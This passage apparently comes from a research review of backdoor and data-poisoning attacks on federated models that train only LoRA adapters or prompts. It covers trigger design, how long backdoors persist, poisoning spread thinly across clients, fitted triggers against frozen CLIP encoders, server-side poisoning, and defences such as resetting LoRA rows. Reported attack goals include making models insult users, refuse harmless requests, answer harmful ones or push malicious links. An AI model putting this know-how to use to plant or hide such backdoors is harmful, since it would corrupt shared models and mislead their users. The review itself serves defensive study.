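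The CIFAR-10 figures are difficult to interpret. With full fine-tuning, ASR reached 95% by round 30, but a lifespan of 90 means it never exceeded 60% after round 90, even though the attackers were supposed to stay until round 200. Either the model lost the backdoor during the attack, or this row counts rounds differently. If the stated definition of lifespan applies, the backdoor ended when the attack did at LoRA rank 32 and lasted only 30 rounds longer at rank 2. The very long lifespans on EuroSat may therefore not be typical.

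Vuillod and colleagues also tested the Swin Transformer, an image model whose attention works within local windows, and found the same effect of rank.

### One slowdown can produce both orders

A simple model shows why the length of the attack can reverse the ranking. Suppose the backdoor's strength grows as $1 - e^{-\kappa T}$ during an attack of $T$ rounds and then decays at a rate $\mu$ per round. It stays above 0.6 for

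$$\frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{1 - e^{-\kappa T}}{0.6}$$

rounds after the attack. Let full fine-tuning have $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.004$, and let LoRA reduce both by a factor of 2.5.

| Attack window | Survival after the attack, full fine-tuning | Survival after the attack, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 30 rounds | 115 rounds | 95 rounds |
| 200 rounds | 128 rounds | 319 rounds |

After a short attack, LoRA has learned too little of the backdoor for slower forgetting to make up the difference. After a long one, both versions have learned nearly all of it, so how long it lasts depends only on how fast they forget it. The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out that a backdoor can keep strengthening after ASR levels off. Still, it shows that a single mechanism can explain both why LoRA learns a backdoor slowly and why the backdoor then persists.

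The choice of window also affects how attacks compare. With full fine-tuning and a 30-round window, A3FL's backdoor lasted longest. With 200 rounds the ranking changed, and DBA became particularly effective. Vuillod and colleagues conclude that A3FL's backdoor had lasted longest in the short window because it was learned quickly. At rank 2, DBA and Neurotoxin backdoors were learned more slowly than the baseline and disappeared sooner, even with the 200-round window. Neurotoxin depends on finding parameters that honest clients rarely change, and a rank-2 correction may contain few of them.

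### Do honest clients overwrite less?

The researchers' explanation is that low-rank models change less after the attack, so honest training takes longer to erase the backdoor. They measured the change over every 50 rounds as

$$\sigma = \mathrm{std}(\theta^t - \theta^{t-50})$$

where $\theta^t$ is the model's parameters at round $t$. After round 500, $\sigma$ at rank 2 was about 50 times lower than in full fine-tuning. At rank 32 it was about ten times lower than in full fine-tuning. Faster drops in ASR went with higher values of $\sigma$.

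This supports the explanation much more strongly if $\theta$ covers only the trained parameters, but the formula doesn't show whether it does. If $\theta$ also includes the frozen parameters, their zero changes lower $\sigma$ even when the trained parameters move as much as they do in full fine-tuning. If only one parameter in $N$ moves, $\sigma$ falls by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, which is 8.5 at rank 32 and 32 at rank 2. These factors are close to the reported ones, so in that case the trained LoRA parameters would be moving only a little less than in full fine-tuning, and the low $\sigma$ would be weak evidence of how fast honest clients overwrite a backdoor stored in them.

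Plots of the features avoid this problem. Vuillod and colleagues made them with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data onto a plane and tries to keep similar points together. At round 200, triggered images formed a cluster near the target class with both rank-2 LoRA and full fine-tuning. By round 1,200, the triggered images had returned to their true classes under full fine-tuning, but the rank-2 model still clustered them. The rest of the rank-2 map had also changed less.

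The plotted features come from just below the head, so the rank-2 model had learned to move triggered images towards the target class before they reached the head. It did this using only corrections to the query and value matrices. A backdoor can therefore form in a vision transformer even when the feed-forward matrices are frozen. Lelle's test on a language model left open whether this was possible.

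When Vuillod and colleagues also added LoRA to the feed-forward parts, the number of trainable parameters rose sixfold by their count. The backdoor then did not last as long, and its lifespan was closer to that under full fine-tuning, though less stable. This fits their explanation, since honest clients had more ways to change the network. Knowing only that a model uses LoRA at rank 8 is therefore not enough to predict how long a backdoor will last in it.

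### Resetting part of LoRA

If a backdoor lasts because it is overwritten slowly, forcing the model to relearn should make it fade sooner. To test this, Vuillod and colleagues reset 1% of the columns of $A$ and 1% of the rows of $B$ to their initial values every five rounds. In a matrix of width 768, that is about eight columns and eight rows. They chose a different set each time, so resetting every column and row once took 500 rounds.

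At rank 2, after a 200-round baseline attack, the backdoor disappeared within a few hundred rounds instead of lasting past round 1,500. Clean accuracy differed by less than 0.5 percentage points. The other three attacks gave the same result. After each reset, honest clients retrain the lost parameters for the real task, but nothing in their data restores the response to the trigger.

This is the best evidence for the overwriting explanation, because the experiment changed the amount of relearning directly and kept the rank the same. Resetting also requires little as a defence, since the server needs no trigger, no clean test images and no way to identify attackers. The paper recommends combining it with a low rank, which slows the attack while resetting speeds up recovery.

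Malicious clients who are still taking part can retrain the reset parameters, so resetting mainly helps once they have left. The defence also relies on a clean pre-trained model, because PiSSA's initial values restore part of the original weights, including any backdoor they contain.

### Would a language model behave the same way?

Vuillod and colleagues tested only image models and left language models as an open question. No other group seems to have replicated the reversal, in images or in text.

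*Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, which also compared initialisations, offers some support from single-party training. After clean training on film reviews, a rare-word backdoor in BERT still had an ASR of 99.70% with standard LoRA, but 42.57% with PiSSA. On LLaMA the figures were 100% and 98.68%, so the benefit varied widely between models. PiSSA trains the largest components of the weights, which may sometimes let clean data overwrite more of the backdoor. But these backdoors were in the pre-trained weights, whereas attackers in a federation write theirs into the LoRA matrices that honest clients continue to train.

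Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor in a language model can last in the embeddings of rare words, which image models lack. Full fine-tuning can change these embeddings, but LoRA on attention matrices freezes them, so an attacker cannot store anything there. With a rare trigger, a backdoor could therefore last a long time under full fine-tuning too, and the gap between the methods could shrink or even reverse.

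Current experiments on federated language models do not test this. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, planted backdoors with an ASR above 90% using rank-4 LoRA, but the poisoned examples stayed in the clients' data for all 100 rounds, so the model had no clean phase in which to forget the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues had their malicious server wait until after the last round to plant its backdoor because they expected honest updates to weaken anything planted earlier. Waiting may be less necessary at a low rank. But they found LoRA hard to train in their federation at ranks of 256 or below, so the ranks at which the image backdoors lasted longest may not always be practical.

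Whether LoRA helps or hurts also depends on how long training lasts. The clients in that federation make one pass through their data, which takes about 125 rounds. In a run that short, the protection from learning the backdoor slowly could outweigh the harm from forgetting it slowly. Persistence becomes the greater danger if federated training continues, or if someone later fine-tunes the finished model with the same LoRA matrices.

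### Would truly frozen layers behave the same way?

LoRA changes what the layers compute, so its results do not transfer directly to a frozen backbone. The closest evidence on freezing is in Cui, Han and colleagues' *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025). In a non-federated experiment, they planted a backdoor in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with a trigger chosen so that training on clean film reviews would also reinforce the backdoor. They then trained the model on clean data, first film reviews and then mathematics and programming tasks. The table compares three ways of handling that last stage.

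| Method in the last stage | ASR | Film-review accuracy | Programming accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train every parameter | 67% | 80.83% | 45.80% |
| Train every parameter, with some film reviews mixed in | 100% | 87.79% | 46.20% |
| Freeze some parameters | 100% | 94.95% | 9.80% |

Freezing preserved the backdoor, but so did mixing in film reviews while every parameter remained trainable. Cui and colleagues conclude that methods for preserving old skills also preserve the backdoor attached to them. Freezing also kept the model from learning much programming. The researchers did not test freezing with an ordinary trigger. When every parameter was trainable, ordinary rare-token triggers often faded. In a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, clean training on film reviews reduced ASR from 87% to 4%.

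In their experiment, freezing began after the attack, so it protected weights that the attacker had already poisoned. If a federation freezes the backbone from the start, the attacker can't change it, and any backdoor must be in the head or another trainable part. Honest clients' updates are all confined to the same few parameters, which might erase the backdoor quickly. But these updates may also leave the trigger weight unchanged, as in the worked example for a linear head.

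Training an existing head on clean data hardly weakened Qin and colleagues' backdoor. But that backdoor had formed while clients were training the whole network, so the backbone probably responded to the trigger much more strongly than an ordinary one would.

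## How well do backdoors work in federated language models that train only adapters?

Backdoors can work very well in these models. In most tests where every client held some poisoned data, a rank-4 LoRA model gave the attacker's output on more than 90% of triggered inputs. When four of ten clients were malicious, this rate varied much more, from 7% to 92% for one attack goal. Freezing the original weights therefore does not prevent a backdoor. These experiments provide little evidence on whether it makes one harder to plant, because almost none repeated the attack with full fine-tuning.

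Researchers in this area often use "adapter" for any small set of added weights, and most of them mean LoRA. Some already assume that federated models that train only adapters are vulnerable to backdoors. For example, *IndexGuard* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) starts from this assumption and proposes a defence.

### Four malicious clients among ten

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked three language models of about seven billion parameters each: LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Ten clients trained rank-32 LoRA matrices, and all ten took part in every round. The number of rounds is given as 20 in the main text but 10 in the appendix.

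On LLaMA, the clients trained 16.8 million parameters, or 0.25% of the model. Attaching rank-32 LoRA to two attention matrices in each of the 32 blocks gives that number. The feed-forward matrices were therefore probably frozen, as they were in Vuillod and colleagues' main image experiments.

From the first round on, four malicious clients each poisoned half of their data and multiplied their updates by 1.2 before uploading them. If all clients held equal amounts of data, a fifth of the training data was poisoned. The attackers in Vuillod and colleagues' study poisoned about 1.25%.

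The attackers used five kinds of trigger:

- the made-up word "BadMagic" at a random position
- one of three words, chosen at random
- all three of those words, scattered through the prompt
- "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the prompt
- "Current year: 2024" at the start of the prompt

Each trigger was tested with four goals: making the model insult the user, refuse a harmless request, label a film review as negative, or answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The table shows how often the model did each of these under FedAvg, averaged over the five triggers.

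| Goal | LLaMA, no trigger | LLaMA, trigger | Qwen, no trigger | Qwen, trigger | Mistral, no trigger | Mistral, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult the user | 1.0% | 68.1% | 4.6% | 33.9% | 0.0% | 23.8% |
| Refuse a harmless request | 0.4% | 61.3% | 0.3% | 56.1% | 1.1% | 31.9% |
| Call a review negative | 45.3% | 71.6% | 36.8% | 70.0% | 37.6% | 60.5% |
| Answer a harmful request | 44.0% | 47.2% | 29.6% | 32.4% | 51.3% | 42.9% |

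ASR varied widely around these averages. For insults, ASR on LLaMA ranged from 44% with the year as the trigger to 92% with the three scattered words. On Mistral, it ranged from 7% to 38%.

The attack may also have badly damaged the models. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 255,749 under FedAvg. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, and guessing uniformly would give a perplexity equal to the model's vocabulary size. That size is 32,000 for LLaMA 2 and well below 255,749 for the other two models. Either the attacked model predicted ordinary text worse than uniform guessing would, or the measurement was faulty. If the damage was real, the attack did not preserve the model's normal behaviour, which a backdoor is supposed to do.

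### Why the rate without the trigger matters

A backdoor's effect is the rate of the target behavior with the trigger minus the rate without it. Subtracting barely changes the results for insults and refusals, because the models hardly ever insulted users or refused harmless requests without the trigger.

In the jailbreak tests, LLaMA answered 48% of harmful requests with the trigger "BadMagic" and 44% without it. With 100 requests, that is a difference of four answers, which is less than the standard error of about seven if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Mistral complied less often with the trigger than without it, on average.

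The malicious clients did affect LLaMA, though. With Chen and colleagues' defence, which excludes suspected attackers, LLaMA answered at most 1% of harmful requests without the trigger. So the attack had apparently weakened the model's refusals for every user, which is a serious failure but not a backdoor. Chen and colleagues point out that the attack targets a general willingness to comply, so the model has no specific output to tie to the trigger.

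The film reviews need a different correction. Some of the test reviews were presumably negative, so "negative" was often the right answer, and the backdoor could change only the others. Dividing the increase by the room available gives a fairer figure:

$$\frac{\text{rate with trigger} - \text{rate without}}{100\% - \text{rate without}}$$

For LLaMA this is $26.2/54.7$, or 48%. The same calculation gives 68% for insults and 6% for harmful requests. The calculation assumes the trigger never turns a "negative" answer into a "positive" one.

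### Removing refusals with very few parameters

An attacker who only wants to remove a model's refusals does not need a trigger. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) studied this attack in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, using a federation of 15 clients, up to five of them malicious. The honest clients trained four chat models on medical exam questions or mathematics problems, while the malicious ones trained on harmful questions with harmful answers. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, as judged by an OpenAI model, and does not measure a backdoor.

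The experiment is still useful because it compares three methods that train very different numbers of parameters. (IA)³ learns multipliers that scale particular activations inside the attention and feed-forward layers. LayerNorm tuning adjusts the multipliers already in the normalisation layers.

| Method | Trainable parameters in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Share of the model | Typical ASR by round 20, all four models |
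|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 40.0 million | 0.59% | over 70% |
| (IA)³ | 0.6 million | 0.009% | 40–60% |
| LayerNorm tuning | 0.3 million | 0.004% | 40–60% |

Before fine-tuning, all four models answered fewer than 4% of harmful requests. Training at least 60 times fewer parameters than LoRA weakened the attack but left it effective. Slow learning may again explain some of the weakening. Li and colleagues give only one learning rate, 0.001. Without attackers, LoRA improved every model on the medical questions, but the other two methods sometimes made a model worse. A method that learns the honest task poorly will probably learn the attacker's task poorly too.

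These results do not show that (IA)³ or LayerNorm tuning could learn a backdoor. Refusal is an existing behavior, and scaling down existing features may be enough to suppress it. A backdoor also needs a response to the trigger. If the frozen model already has such a response, multipliers could strengthen it. In the worked example for a linear head, multiplying the right internal value by eight would increase the trigger's shift from 0.5 to 4. But multipliers could not create a new response as easily as LoRA can.

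The honest clients' training data mattered about as much as the method. With three malicious clients and LoRA on Phi-3.5-Mini, a smaller chat model, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests was 83.5% when the honest clients trained on medical questions and 49.5% when they trained on mathematics. The number of trainable parameters was the same in both cases.

In another run, the attackers left after about five rounds, but ASR hardly changed over roughly six more rounds of honest medical training. Clients that trained on examples of harmless behaviour then brought it below 10% within four rounds. The run was much too short to compare with the backdoor lifespans that Vuillod and colleagues measured over hundreds of rounds, but the result fits the idea that honest training erases only what it happens to overwrite.

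### How many malicious clients does a backdoor need?

Four malicious clients out of ten is a large minority. Chen and colleagues also tested fewer, apparently with the insult goal on LLaMA. The last row of this table comes from their main results.

| Malicious clients | Average ASR | Weakest trigger | Strongest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10.0% | 0% | 37.0% |
| 2 of 10 | 15.9% | 2.0% | 36.0% |
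| 3 of 10 | 37.9% | 3.8% | 72.6% |
| 4 of 10 | 68.1% | 44.2% | 92.0% |

A lone attacker who poisoned half of its data usually achieved little. However, individual results were erratic. For "Discussing OpenAI", ASR was 0% with one attacker, 36% with two, 4% with three and 81% with four, so small differences between results are unreliable.

The attack success rate also rose with the share of data poisoned. With four attackers, it averaged 28% when each poisoned a fifth of its data and 75% when each poisoned four fifths.

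A lone attacker could try to make up for being outnumbered by scaling up its update, as in model replacement. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model collapsed and produced strings such as "2024 2024" when the malicious clients multiplied their updates by 2 instead of 1.2. LoRA may make scaling riskier because a layer uses the product $BA$, so doubling the changes to both matrices quadruples the part of the correction that comes from multiplying the two changes together. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attackers scaled their updates by far more than 2, but in models without LoRA. Chen and colleagues did not try scaling with full fine-tuning, so the collapse may have had nothing to do with LoRA.

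### Poisoned data in every client

An attacker can avoid being outweighed by honest clients if it poisons their training data instead of joining the federation. It can publish poisoned examples where many organisations collect data, and these clients will then train on them without knowing. This differs from the default threat model because no client is malicious and the attacker controls only some of the data.

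In their signal-aggregation study, Zhao and colleagues gave ten honest clients quiz questions, 10% of which were poisoned. The clients trained Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B with rank-4 LoRA for 100 rounds. The attack success rate was between 92.8% and 99.5%. The ordinary word "Firstly" worked as well as a trigger as rare strings such as "cf" and "tq", so an attacker does not need a trigger that looks suspicious.

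*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a second study by an overlapping team, spread the poison over 25 clients and kept the same rank, number of rounds and 10% share. The attacker wanted the model to add a sentence inviting the user to click a malicious link. An unpoisoned model is very unlikely to produce that sentence, so the rate without the trigger should be close to zero. The table shows ASR without any defence on four question-answering datasets.

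| Trigger | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | 98.08% | 78.15% | 99.00% | 99.45% |
| A fixed sentence | 95.42% | 94.25% | 99.20% | 99.55% |
| Words in two parts of the prompt | 21.46% | 47.95% | 96.79% | 99.20% |
| Biblical style | 92.33% | 99.90% | 99.80% | 99.30% |

The two-part trigger was the only one that often failed, and it did so on the two datasets whose questions come without a passage. On those datasets, the attacker put the trigger words in the instruction and the question. On the other two, the attacker put them in the passage and the question, and the backdoor worked almost every time, so rank 4 was evidently enough for a two-part trigger placed that way.

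Checking clean accuracy would not have revealed the attack. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by at most 4.3 percentage points, and in several cases it rose slightly.

The researchers also planted a backdoor in nine models on FreebaseQA, from one billion to 70 billion parameters. ASR was between 78% and 99%, with no steady trend by size. Mistral-7B reached 97.80%, so its low rates in *FedGraph* probably reflect that experiment rather than a general resistance to backdoors. Low rank can't explain the weaker attacks in *FedGraph* either, because those attacks used rank 32. The studies differ in learning rate, number of rounds and target output, any of which could matter, but the most obvious difference is that six of the ten clients in *FedGraph* had no poisoned data.

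Both studies with honest clients also offer evidence on why LoRA sometimes fails to learn a backdoor. They used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. *Breaking PEFT Limitations* used the same rate, and its rank-8 LoRA reached an ASR of only 15.51% with the trigger "mn". But the clients here passed through their data 100 times, and the attacker chose the outputs of the poisoned examples, whereas the "mn" attack left every label correct. With more training and a clearer signal, LoRA learned the trigger almost perfectly at an even lower rank. This supports the view that LoRA fails mainly because it learns backdoors slowly, and that 100 rounds gave it enough time.

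### Why thinly spread poison adds up

Spreading the poison evenly across clients seems to work better than concentrating it in a few. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned 2% of every client's data, ASR was above 70%, and at rates of 6% and higher it levelled off near 95%. They then varied the number of affected clients at a poisoning rate of 10%. ASR was below 1% with one affected client in ten and a little over 60% with four. If the 10% refers to each affected client's own data, as it does in the matching test in *ProtegoFed*, then with four affected clients 4% of all the data was poisoned. That is twice as much as when every client had 2%, but the backdoor was no stronger.

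One likely reason is that poison has diminishing returns within a client. Once the local model has learned the trigger, further poisoned examples produce little gradient, so five times as much poison does not make the client's update five times as malicious. Updates from unaffected clients then dilute it, which cannot happen when every client has some poison.

Zhao and colleagues describe the build-up as a signal that survives averaging. They estimate a backdoor direction $\hat{v}$ by subtracting the average update of the clean clients from that of the affected clients and scaling the result to length 1. They then split the global update $\Delta$ into the part along $\hat{v}$ and the rest, and compare the squared lengths:

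$$\mathrm{BSNR} = \frac{\|\mathrm{Proj}_{\hat{v}}(\Delta)\|^2}{\|\Delta - \mathrm{Proj}_{\hat{v}}(\Delta)\|^2}$$

The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR) rises with the number of affected clients. Suppose each of ten clients contributes random variation of length 5, in unrelated directions, and each affected client also pushes by 1 in a shared backdoor direction. Averaging shrinks the random variation to $5/\sqrt{10}$, or about 1.6, however many clients are affected. The average backdoor push grows from 0.1 with one affected client to 1 with all ten.

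| Affected clients | Backdoor part of the average | Random part of the average | BSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.004 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.064 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Averaging almost removes a push from a single client, but it preserves a push shared by all ten and reduces the random variation. The example leaves out the part of the real task that all clients learn, which averaging also preserves.

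In the experiments, the peak ratio grew more slowly than in this example. It rose roughly in proportion to the share of affected clients until half were affected, then fell. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to the measurement, because too few clean clients remain to estimate the direction well. The ratio helps explain the threat, but it cannot be calculated for their main experiments, which tested the worst case, because every client was affected and there was no clean group to subtract.

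The ratio also peaks while the model is learning the trigger. It then declines, even though the backdoor remains, because triggered examples produce little gradient once the model gives the attacker's intended output.

This theory is not specific to LoRA. Updates to a full model would average the same way, so the theory gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be safer or more dangerous when poisoning is widespread.

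### Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning

The studies of clients described so far show that an adapter-only backdoor is possible. Testing whether freezing helps or hurts would require running the same attack on the same language model with every parameter trainable, as Vuillod and colleagues did for images. *FedGraph*, *ProtegoFed*, the signal-aggregation study and *PEFT-as-an-Attack* do not include this comparison.

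*When the Aggregator Cheats* does report results for both methods, but its attacker is the server. Honest clients train a question-answering model, and after the last round the server fine-tunes it on poisoned examples. When a medical question ends with a phrase such as "Can you suggest a clinic?", the model includes an advertisement for a particular clinic in its answer. Zhu and colleagues tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on two medical datasets, with poisoned examples based either on the clients' real data or on text the server had reconstructed from their updates.

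| Source of the poisoned text | Dataset 1, full fine-tuning | Dataset 1, LoRA | Dataset 2, full fine-tuning | Dataset 2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' real data | 95% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Reconstructed with GPT-4.1 | 95% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Reconstructed with DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 90% |

The largest gap is five answers out of 100, which is too small to show a difference. On mental-health questions, LoRA gave a weaker backdoor than full fine-tuning in one model and a stronger one in another.

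Even a clear difference would be hard to apply to ordinary LoRA, because these runs used rank 1,024 on all four attention matrices, which gives about 870 million trainable parameters, or 11% of the model. In LLaMA-3.1-8B the key and value matrices have only 1,024 rows, so a rank-1,024 correction can change them in any way that full fine-tuning could. Zhu and colleagues had difficulty training lower ranks, but their settings may be the cause, since *ProtegoFed* trained models of similar size at rank 4.

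Whether the attacker is a client or the server matters even more. Freezing restricts what a malicious client can change, but a malicious server holds the whole model and can alter any part of it just before release. Honest updates neither dilute the server's changes nor overwrite them later.

LoRA could still hinder such a server by revealing less about the clients' data, because the server needs text that resembles theirs. In a test with 200 examples, a tenth of which contained the trigger, poisoning with a public medical dataset gave an ASR of only 32%. Text invented by a language model gave 93% but lowered the average score of the model's ordinary answers from 7.69 to 4.67 out of 10. The clients' real data gave 95% and a score of 7.47. The server therefore tries to reconstruct the clients' text from the updates.

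Zhu and colleagues prove that LoRA of rank $r$ limits the server to at most $r$ dimensions of a layer's gradient at a single training step. Their attack successfully reconstructed text from LLaMA-3.1-8B at rank 1,024, which exposes a quarter of the model's 4,096 dimensions. Rank 4 would expose only four, which might be too few to recover useful text, but they did not test the attack at such low ranks.

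## Can the frozen backbone itself be the weak point?

A frozen backbone can help an attacker in two ways. First, its features never change, so a malicious client can design a trigger to suit them. Such triggers work very well, but no one has shown that full fine-tuning would stop them. Second, if the supplier of the weights has planted a backdoor, freezing tends to preserve it. In direct comparisons, full fine-tuning often removes more of the backdoor than freezing does, although a single party, rather than a federation, trained the models in those tests.

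### Steering the features of a frozen model

The clearest examples of fitted triggers come from attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a dog", one per class, and picks the class with the closest match. In federated prompt tuning, clients freeze both encoders and usually train only a few vectors that replace the words around the class name.

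Tuning text prompts is close to training the linear head analysed earlier. The image features stay fixed, and the text vectors act as the class weights, which clients can change only through the prompt.

Suppose an image of a cat has a similarity of 0.30 with "cat" and 0.20 with the attacker's target class, so the attacker has to close a gap of 0.10. If an arbitrary patch closes 0.01 of it, the poisoned prompt must close the other 0.09, and averaging with honest clients makes that harder. A trigger chosen to move the image's features towards the target class might close 0.08, leaving 0.02 for the prompt. If the trigger closes more than 0.10, the attacker doesn't need a poisoned update.

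*BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *ShadowFPT* (Zhai and colleagues) both attack federated prompt tuning in this way. Malicious clients adjust the trigger against the frozen encoders, train their prompts on triggered images and upload only the prompts. *SABRE-FL* (2025) models the threat similarly, with a trigger that is nearly invisible but shifts the image's CLIP features.

| | *BadPromptFL* | *ShadowFPT* |
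|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ResNet-50 or a vision transformer | Vision transformer |
| Datasets | 8 | 3 |
| Malicious clients | 10% to 40%, working together | 1 of 20 |
| Rounds | 100 | 20 |
| Trigger | Faint noise over the whole image | 32-by-32-pixel patch in a corner |
| ASR under plain averaging | 63–97% | 92–100% |
| Clean accuracy | Within 1.6 points of a model without an attack | On average 2.2 points below a model under a rival attack |

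The *BadPromptFL* figures in the last two rows come from tests in which clients had similar data. Zhang and colleagues do not say what share of those clients was malicious. They varied the share in tests where clients held different classes, and ASR came close to 100% in most cases once more than 20% of clients were malicious.

Their backdoor also formed quickly, reaching a high attack success rate within the first 10 to 20 rounds. In the sketch experiment, backdoors with a fixed white pattern were still getting stronger after 50 rounds. The models and datasets differ, but a fitted trigger seems to remove much of the delay that a frozen backbone causes.

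### How much does the trigger contribute?

*ShadowFPT* compares triggers. The table shows their attack success rate (ASR) under FedAvg with one malicious client, averaged over datasets of everyday objects, flowers and human actions. Image prompts are trainable vectors inside the image encoder.

| Attack | Text prompts | Image prompts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 3.2% | 3.6% | 15.5% |
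| Pattern blended into the image | 34.9% | 24.2% | 51.7% |
| A3FL, which optimises its trigger during training | 70.8% | 39.1% | 73.0% |
| *ShadowFPT* | 97.5% | 98.2% | 99.2% |

The fixed trigger pattern mostly failed, as expected if freezing limits poisoning, although one attacker had only 20 rounds to plant it. When the attacker fitted the trigger to the same frozen model, freezing gave almost no protection.

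Zhai and colleagues' headline comparison makes the gap look larger because it averages results over nine ways of combining updates, most of them designed to resist attacks. For text prompts on the object dataset, their attack had an average ASR of 90.36%, compared with 19.81% for the best rival, A3FL. With plain averaging of updates, the ASRs were 92.41% and 64.58%.

The set-up also favoured the attacker. Each client held five classes that no other client had, and the attack used the malicious client's own images of the target class. Honest clients therefore apparently had no images of that class with which to correct what the model learned about it. *BadPromptFL* reached high rates even when clients had similar data, so fitted triggers do not depend on this advantage.

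An earlier section asked whether Arazzi and colleagues' fitted trigger was a backdoor or an evasion attack that would fool an unpoisoned model. Zhai and colleagues ran a test that could distinguish the two. On the object dataset, averaged over the nine aggregation rules, the fitted trigger had an ASR of 49.75% without poisoned prompt updates and 90.36% with them. More than half of the attack's success therefore required no tampering with training.

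Zhang and colleagues do not report how often their trigger fools a model whose prompts have not been poisoned. The trigger is noise that changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, a common limit for evasion attacks. ASR rose with the share of malicious clients, which suggests that the poisoned prompts mattered. But those clients also pooled their triggers, so adding clients may simply have produced a better trigger.

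Both papers claim that the malicious updates look like honest ones, but the evidence is weak. Zhai and colleagues show a two-dimensional plot in which the malicious prompt almost coincides with the centre of the honest prompts, while prompts from other attacks lie well outside the honest cluster. They give no similarity score, and a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other dimensions. Zhang and colleagues call their poisoned prompts statistically indistinguishable from honest ones but do not measure the similarity. A defence that compares the size and direction of updates cut their attack's ASR from 71% to 2% on one dataset, so the poisoned prompts evidently differed from honest ones in that case.

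These attacks defeat only the last step of the argument for freezing, which is that existing features may respond weakly to the trigger. With text prompts, the attack leaves the image encoder unchanged, so the encoder learns no trigger detector, but the attacker doesn't need one.

### Would full fine-tuning stop a fitted trigger?

Neither paper tests full fine-tuning, so neither shows that freezing makes backdoor poisoning worse. In full fine-tuning, the server also sends every client the current model, and a malicious client can fit a trigger to that model. A3FL was designed for this situation.

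A fixed backbone gives the attacker more time to prepare the trigger and may make its effect last longer. CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker can prepare the trigger before joining the federation. When clients train only text prompts, they cannot change how the image features respond to the trigger after the attacker leaves. In full fine-tuning, honest clients keep changing the features, which might weaken a trigger fitted to an older version. The prompt studies do not report ASR after the malicious clients have left, so the longer-lasting effect is unconfirmed.

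In the closest comparison, by Vuillod and colleagues, training fewer parameters did not consistently speed up the A3FL attack. But the comparison used LoRA, which changes the features too, so it is weak evidence about a fixed backbone.

Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue in *BadCLIP* that freezing helps an attacker who has little data. In their scenario, a dishonest company tunes the prompts for a customer, with no federation involved. The company trains a small network that generates a separate prompt for each image, so the trigger changes the text features as well as the image features. With 16 training images per class, ASR averaged 99.52% over 11 datasets, and 99.02% on classes missing from the training data. Bai and colleagues say that earlier attacks, which fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder, needed far more data. A malicious client has less control than this company, because honest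 clients train the same prompt.

### How much skill does a fitted trigger need?

These attacks are harder than adding a white square to some images, because the attacker has to understand the model, optimise a trigger and, in *BadPromptFL*, coordinate several clients. A frozen backbone may still offer useful protection against careless or poorly equipped attackers.

The attackers in these studies know the backbone, but this requirement does little to prevent attacks in federated prompt tuning, because every client needs a copy of the backbone to train. The attacker can also prepare the trigger without private data. When Zhai and colleagues prepared it on public photographs from 100 random classes, ASR averaged 97.67% over all datasets, prompt types and aggregation rules, compared with 95.63% when they used the malicious client's own data.

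Delivering the trigger may be harder. An attacker can easily add faint noise to an image file before uploading it, but would find it much harder to control every pixel that a security camera records. The corner patch is closer to something an attacker could print, but Zhai and colleagues added it digitally. So for a model that accepts uploaded files, the main obstacle is the extra skill required, and one capable attacker could turn the method into software for others.

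### Backdoors that arrive with the pre-trained weights

The analysis so far has assumed a clean backbone. If the supplier planted a backdoor in it, honest clients have to remove it, but freezing limits which weights they can change. The attack needs no malicious client. Every client starts from the same poisoned weights, so averaging does not dilute the backdoor, and comparing clients cannot expose it.

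Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, measured how well such backdoors survive clean training. They planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA by full fine-tuning on poisoned data. A single party then trained each model on clean data with one of five methods. P-tuning v1 and v2 both train prompt-like vectors, and v2 adds them at every layer. The table shows ASR on short film reviews after this clean training, for backdoors planted with a different set of film reviews.

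| Model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | "mn" | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| BERT | A fixed sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| BERT | Sentence structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| RoBERTa | "mn" | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 43.8% |
| RoBERTa | A fixed sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 66.3% |
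| RoBERTa | Sentence structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 80.6% | 72.7% | 66.4% |
| LLaMA | "mn" | 33.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
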